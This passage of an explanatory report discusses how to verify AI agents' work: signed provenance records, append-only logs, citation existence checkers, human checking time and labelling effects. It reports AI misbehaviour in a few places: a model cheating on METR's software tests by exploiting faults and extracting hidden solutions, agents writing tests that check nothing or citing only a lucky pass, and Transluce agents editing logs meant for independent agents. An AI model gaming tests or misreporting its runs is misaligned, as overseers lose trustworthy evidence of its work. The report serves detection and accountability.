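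Developers can use an existing standard for such records, the World Wide Web Consortium's PROV, which describes how something came about in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the example, the code and the test report are entities, the test run is an activity, and the AI agent and the person who gave it the task are both agents. PROV also defines the links between them, so a program can trace a figure in a report back to the run that produced it and the code that was tested.

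*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the PROV standard to AI agents by adding their prompts, responses and decisions. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review, argues that scientists need this information because an ordinary record shows which task produced a result but not why the software chose it. The review recommends recording the model's version, its exact input and settings, its confidence, the rule that turned its output into a decision, and the action that followed. PROV only describes events, and anyone can write a false description, so the records also need signatures.

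Two standards for software development supply these. With in-toto, each step in building a program produces a signed statement that lists the files going in and coming out, with their hashes. The project's owner signs a plan of the required steps and of who may sign for each one. A program then checks that every step took place and that its input is the previous step's output:

H(output of step i) = H(input of step i + 1)

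The in-toto project also has a format for test results, which could hold most of the record above.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) grades how far others can trust a build record. At level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it, and at level 3, the service must also keep its signing key out of reach of the build steps. An AI agent's test record needs the same protection as level 3 because the agent often writes the code that the test machine runs.

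A signature cannot reveal that someone deleted a record. For this, developers can use an append-only log, in which new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed unnoticed. The log hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. For four records with hashes h₁ to h₄:

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

Changing or removing any record changes the root. To prove that the third record is in the log, the operator supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), and the verifier recomputes the root. The number of hashes in a proof grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20. The operator has to publish the root regularly, since otherwise it could rebuild the whole log or show different versions to different people.

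Software developers already use these tools. The public registries npm and PyPI accept signed build records for JavaScript and Python packages. Their use for AI agents is at a much earlier stage. *Notarized Agents* (2026) cites several projects from 2025 and 2026, including Signet, Agent Receipts and Agent Passport System, along with drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. One draft belongs to SCITT, an effort to standardise proofs that a signed statement is in an append-only log. Because there are so many separate projects and no finished standard, one company's checker may be unable to read a record from another company's agent.

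### Bad tests, missing runs and private data

A record can be accurate even if the test was worthless. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the longest software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited faults in the tests and extracted hidden solutions. METR's estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated, and it considered neither figure reliable. Signed records would have confirmed that every run took place and produced the recorded score. They could also have helped METR find the suspicious runs, but people would still have had to decide what counted as cheating.

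This problem is common because coding agents often write their own tests, and a test that checks nothing always passes. If the record includes a separate hash of the test files, a program can at least check whether the agent ran the tests that a person approved or changed them first.

An agent can also mislead by reporting only its best run. Suppose a faulty program passes an unreliable test one time in ten. If the agent runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is

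1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If an agent runs a test 20 times and it passes once, the agent can cite a genuine record of that pass. Basu's runtime writes one receipt for every call, so a checker can find the other 19 runs and report one pass in 20. This works only if the log covers every machine the agent can use and the checker looks for runs the agent left out.

Machine-checkable provenance fails if the agent can write the records itself. In some of the Transluce sessions, agents wrote entries in execution logs that only independent agents were supposed to edit. An append-only log would not have prevented this, because it protects records only after they are added. The signing software therefore has to run separately from the agent, and *Epistemic Guard* withholds its signing secrets even from the tools the agent calls.

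The company that runs the agent could still forge records, since it controls both the runtime and the key. *Notarized Agents* proposes that the service receiving the agent's request sign the record instead. If an agent claims to have made a payment, the bank's signature is better evidence than one from the agent's operator. But this requires cooperation from every service the agent uses, and it does not help with a test that runs entirely on the operator's computers.

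Storage is a smaller obstacle. If each record takes one kilobyte and an agent runs 1,000 commands a day, its records take up one megabyte a day. Keeping the complete outputs, assuming 100 kilobytes each, takes 100 megabytes a day per agent, or 100 gigabytes a day for a company with 1,000 agents. The company could keep only the hashes, but then nobody could recount the results or investigate a disputed claim.

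Privacy is harder to protect, because an agent's outputs can include emails, medical records and passwords. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that logs can retain sensitive content or identifiers that link records to people, and recommends restricting access, collecting less data and limiting how long it is kept. Publishing only hashes does not fully solve the problem, because if an output is one of a few hundred possible diagnoses, anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each output before hashing it prevents this, as long as the number stays secret. The company can later delete the output and the number, leaving a public hash that reveals nothing. But it can then no longer prove what the agent did, so it has to decide in advance how long someone might need that proof.

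## How much human checking is left

Automatic checks are fast, but they save less human time than one might expect, because they mostly establish whether a source exists and most of the work is reading it. The table compares the eight cases on the five questions of existence, identity, integrity, support and truth.

| Case | What the machine answers | Share of items covered | Cheapest way to fool it | Who pays | Left to a person |
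|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large audits | Existence; identity in part | 77% of references by identifier, 82% by title | Leave out the identifier, or borrow a real title | Research groups | Confirm each suspect reference |
| İlter's first audit | Existence | 68% of references | Attach a real DOI to false details | The researcher | Clear the false alarms |
| Conferences and arXiv | Existence | All accepted papers at ACL; unknown at arXiv | Cite a real but irrelevant paper | Organisers and volunteers | Confirm every flag before punishing anyone |
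| Court filings | Existence, identity, exact quotations | About 90% of citations in one test | Paraphrase without quotation marks | The filer, then the other side and the judge | Read the case |
| Hoax papers with DOIs | Existence, identity | Every registered work | Post a preprint | Publishers and registries | Notice that the content is false |
| Signed photographs | Integrity; identity in part | Unknown; one platform in eight showed a label | Photograph a screen | Camera makers and platforms | Judge the scene and the caption |
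| Research assistants | Existence; support, with errors | At least 94% of leading models' links worked | Quote a real page selectively | AI companies, then readers | Read the passage in context |
| Agents' test results | Whether the run took place, and its result | Few agents so far | Write a test that checks nothing | The company running the agent | Judge the tests |

None of these checks establishes whether a claim is true. Software can check whether a source supports a claim only for court filings, research assistants and test results, because in those cases it can access the content itself (the opinion, the web page or the test output). A DOI registry holds only a description of the article, which isn't enough for that check.

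In *RefVerifier*, Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) tried to extend support checks to scientific manuscripts. Their tool downloads the works a manuscript cites and uses an AI model to check whether each one supports the sentence that cites it. It found the full text of 571 of 992 references (57.6 per cent). The share was 86 per cent in computer science but only 35 per cent in biomedicine. Of the 421 works it could not get, 231 had no free copy anywhere, so better software would not have retrieved them.

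Coverage also depends on how many parties have to cooperate. A company that runs an agent can record every command by changing its own software. A signed photograph requires several companies to cooperate, and even taking a screenshot of it discards the provenance record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

How much human confirmation an alarm needs depends on the harm a false one would do. An AI research assistant can respond to a false alarm by dropping the link and searching again, but a conference that acts on one rejects an honest author's paper.

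### A model of the time it takes

The human time left after an automatic check is roughly:

human time = flagged items × minutes to resolve each + claims read × minutes to judge support

In a hypothetical report with 50 references, each supporting one claim, a person might need 2 minutes to confirm by hand that a reference exists and 10 minutes to judge whether it supports the claim. Checking everything would take 50 × 2 + 50 × 10 = 600 minutes. If a tool did the existence checks and flagged five references, and each flag took 5 minutes to resolve, the total would be 5 × 5 + 50 × 10 = 525 minutes, a saving of 12.5 per cent. If every reference were real and the tool raised no false alarms, it would save 100 minutes, or 17 per cent.

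An estimate of five flagged citations per paper may be optimistic, since *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes a tool that leaves about 5 to 10 per paper for a person to check. With ten, the saving falls to 8 per cent.

The manual existence checks would have taken 100 minutes, so the tool saves time only if the five flags take less than 20 minutes each. If the *GhostCite* reviewers worked full time, each flag took them about an hour. They probably spent less than that, and their flags were hard cases left over from several automatic searches. But at an hour each, the five flags in the example would take longer than the manual checks.

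Developers sometimes advertise much larger savings. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) reports that a tool audited 916 references in about 90 minutes and cut audit time by 95 to 98 per cent. These figures come from the tool's developers and cover faults such as wrong DOIs and retracted articles. A 98 per cent cut to the 100 minutes of existence checks in the example would shorten the whole job by 16 per cent.

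The assumption that matters most is the 10 minutes for judging support. Researchers have measured shorter times under easier conditions:

- In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used several tools to check claims in data-driven articles. They reached six verdicts on average in 24.3 minutes, or about 4 minutes per verdict.
- For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators took about 3 minutes per claim, with up to ten candidate web pages already in front of them.
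- In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), annotators took 31 seconds per claim when an AI-written summary cited a passage, and 9 seconds when it cited the exact words behind the claim.

The table puts these times into the example and keeps the other assumptions.

| Time to judge support | Without the tool | With the tool | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (assumed) | 600 min | 525 min | 12.5% |
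| 4 minutes | 300 min | 225 min | 25% |
| 3 minutes | 250 min | 175 min | 30% |
| 31 seconds | 126 min | 51 min | 60% |
| 9 seconds | 108 min | 33 min | 70% |

The existence checker saves 75 minutes in every row. Cutting the support check from 10 minutes to 31 seconds saves 474 minutes. A research assistant that shows the relevant passage beside each claim could save readers much more time than one that only guarantees that the references exist.

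For the shortest times, the annotators judged only the words that the system had selected, so a selective quotation would pass in 9 seconds. None of the three studies timed people reading whole scientific papers, so 10 minutes may be too low for a journal article. Papers also often make several claims per reference. The manuscripts Mocan and colleagues used to time their tool had a median of 39 references and about 60 claims. At that ratio, a paper with 50 references would make about 78 claims, and the saving in the first row would fall below 9 per cent.

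### Reading a sample

Few people will spend nine hours checking a report, so most will check only some of the claims. If a reader resolves the five flags and checks ten claims chosen at random, the work takes 5 × 5 + 10 × 10 = 125 minutes. Without the tool it would take 200 minutes, so the tool saves 37.5 per cent of the time. Existence checkers save a larger share of the time for people who check fewer claims.

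If k of the 50 claims are unsupported, the probability that a random sample of ten contains at least one of them is

1 − C(50 − k, 10) / C(50, 10)

where C(n, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten items from n.

| Unsupported claims among 50 | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 69% | 1 |
| 12 | 95% | 2.4 |

The last row is close to the best model in the comparison of research assistants, about a quarter of whose citations failed. A sample of ten will nearly always expose a report like that, but it leaves four in five of the unsupported claims unread. Ten clean results are weak reassurance, since they would turn up more than 5 per cent of the time even if 11 of the 50 claims were unsupported. Sampling therefore suits an editor who has to accept or reject a report better than a doctor who wants to act on one sentence in it and should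 read the source for that sentence.

An AI judge could choose which claims a person reads. In a test on eight manuscripts, RefVerifier agreed with a human annotator on 71 per cent of 145 claim-source pairs. In most of the disagreements, the tool was more cautious than the annotator. It rated 25 of 118 claims "partially supported" where the annotator had chosen "supported". Suppose it finds the full text for 29 of the 50 references and flags six of the claims that cite them. A person who accepted its other verdicts would read those six claims and the 21 it could not check, and finish in 295 minutes instead of 525.

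That would save much more human checking than any existence checker does, but the saving depends on how often the tool approves an unsupported claim. The eight manuscripts contained too few unsupported claims to measure this. Eleven experienced reviewers who tried the tool liked it but were reluctant to accept a "supported" verdict without looking at the source.

### Whether people open the sources

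The model depends on someone doing the reading. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots in May 2025. Almost 95 per cent said they verified answers at least some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with no citations, one or five, and the links were either relevant to the answer or taken at random from earlier questions. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8 per cent). This figure overstates how much they read, because moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check.

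The answers without citations got an average trust rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. Ding and colleagues' analysis only weakly supports their conclusion that even random citations raise trust. A citation raised trust by 0.39 points, but a random one raised it by 0.27 points less, and they do not report whether the remaining 0.12 differs reliably from zero. When participants had looked at a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Random citations therefore seem to raise trust somewhat, mainly among people who don't look at them.

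Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with that instruction, the students clicked on about 12 per cent of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate of the nine, and mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also found, from browsing data, that people very rarely click on the sources in Google's AI summaries.

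People can reasonably skip checking when little is at stake, and many of the questions in these studies were casual. But when so few people check, nearly everyone who sees a wrong citation may fail to notice the error.

### Whether a "verified" mark replaces checking

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most of the screenshots carried source icons or a sign of high or low confidence. Among people shown a confidence sign, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 out of 5 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. Correct answers also got 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so stated confidence affected ratings as much as correctness did. In an interview, one user took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked: "you double-checked,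 you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

A more prominent mark has a larger effect. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 81 people rate three short texts from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual). One text had no label, one had a banner identifying it as AI-made, and one had a panel showing how many of its claims were verified, such as "5/5 Claims Verified".

| Label | Average rating of true texts | Average rating of fabricated texts |
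|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 6.28 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 |
| Panel of verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 |

People could tell the true texts from the fabricated ones only with the panel, and the researchers had set every panel by hand to the right answer. In a test on 200 AI answers, the automatic score behind the design did little better than chance. It would rank a correct answer above a hallucinated one about 54 per cent of the time. The researchers did not test what happens when the panel is wrong, but participants would probably have followed a wrong panel too, since they had no other way to tell the texts apart.

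Labels also change how people judge unlabelled items. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge news posts with pictures. When AI-made pictures were labelled, people became slightly better at rejecting false claims illustrated with them. But they also became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, as if a missing label were an endorsement. People could similarly come to trust references that a checker has not flagged, though this study did not involve references.

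An older experiment with 595 people, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023), added signed histories to the pictures and videos in a mock social media feed. The histories helped people recognise deceptive media. However, participants confused the credibility of the history with that of the media itself, and an incomplete history led some of them to disbelieve honest media.

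None of these experiments measured whether marking a source as having passed an existence check makes people less likely to read it. The closest evidence comes from a university course described in *Verified, not generated* (2026), where students treated an "expert-verified" label on AI-written study materials as a substitute for checking. That was sensible because a tutor they knew had done the work, but the label can stay in place after the checking has become superficial. The article therefore recommends recording what someone checked, who did it and when. For a reference, the mark could read "DOI found, title matches, support not checked", which is less reassuring than "verified" but shows the reader what is left to check.

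### What a computer checks in a mathematical proof

Mathematics offers a much stronger machine check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The publication Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second without a break would need almost 200 days to read it. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further computer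 checks that also confirmed it.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on the author's reputation, and the proof can't rest on a source that nobody has opened.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, it should read:

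if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then Re(s) = 1/2

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function and Re(s) is the real part of the complex number s. If someone had mistakenly added the condition that Re(s) is greater than 1, the statement would be trivially true, because the function has no zeros there, and Lean would accept a proof that had nothing to do with the real problem. A reader therefore has to examine the statement, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms. That takes expertise, but the amount of text does not grow with the length of the proof, whereas a document with 50 references has at least 50 claims to read.

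A program cannot check most empirical evidence as Lean checks a proof, because a proof includes every step, while an empirical paper only reports what researchers observed. No program can tell from the text of a paper on lymphatic tissue in ageing brains whether the researchers saw what they describe in their samples. If they publish their data and code, a program can rerun the statistics and catch a miscalculation, but it would not detect invented measurements. Photographs have the same limit. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that valid credentials do not verify that the event took place. The nearest equivalent to Lean's check is to repeat the experiment, which may cost as much as the original and can give a different result by chance.

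Papers written by AI research agents are an intermediate case, because the agent's stored results can show where a number came from. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a program that compares the numbers in such papers with those results. An agent may store thousands of results, many with the same value for different quantities, so finding 0.87 somewhere in the files doesn't show that the paper attached it to the right experiment. The program has to establish which result each number in the paper refers to, and even a perfect match doesn't show that the experiment was sound.

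### Whether existence checks help reviewers or only move the problem

Supporters of cheap existence checks argue that the checks free people for work that needs judgement. In an hour, a reviewer can look up 30 references at 2 minutes each or judge whether six of them support the claims they are cited for. If a machine does the lookups, at the four cents a paper that Russinovich and colleagues report, the reviewer can spend the hour judging those six. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports a survey of 203 reviewers, of whom 87.7 per cent named time as an obstacle to verifying citations and 47.3 per cent named mental effort. They mostly wanted help with finding and weighing evidence, not a tool that would do the whole job.

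Writing tools can also show people where sources are missing. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a system that lets the model cite only sources the author has supplied. In the paper's benchmark, this eliminated fabricated citations. The model left a placeholder wherever it had no source, which an author can find much more easily than a plausible fabrication.

The argument that automated lookups free up time holds only for people who were already doing lookups themselves, and most reviewers in the *GhostCite* survey were not checking references thoroughly. The tool in the example would give those reviewers an extra 25 minutes of flags to resolve. They would catch more invented references but have less time to read sources.

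Critics can argue that the checks push fabrication into forms that take longer to detect. Someone who can no longer cite an invented paper can cite a real one for something it does not say, which takes a reviewer 10 minutes to discover instead of 2. The Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements did something similar, and misattributed numbers in agents' papers also pass every existence check. But there is no evidence that such checks caused these errors, and court filings may have shifted from invented cases to false quotations because models improved.

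A rough calculation shows when the objection would succeed. Let c be the share of people who would have cited an invented work but now misuse a real one, and h the harm of such a misuse relative to an invented reference. If the check stops everyone else, it reduces total harm as long as

c · h < 1

If a misused source does three times as much damage as an invented one because it stays undetected for longer, the check still helps unless more than a third of the people who would have submitted invented references misuse real ones instead. There is no good estimate of this share, c. It is probably small for careless authors, who did not know that their references were invented and have no reason to replace them with subtler falsehoods. It could be close to 1 for paper mills, which adapt to whatever journals test.

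The case for checking that cited sources exist is therefore strong where most fabrications are accidents, and finding only one or two per paper suggests that they are. The critics are right about forgers, and about any journal that does no further checking after a clean result. A journal could measure the shift by having someone check a few randomly chosen claims in each issue against their sources and record the kinds of error found. If misused sources became more common after the journal introduced a checker, but not at similar journals without one, that would support the critics.
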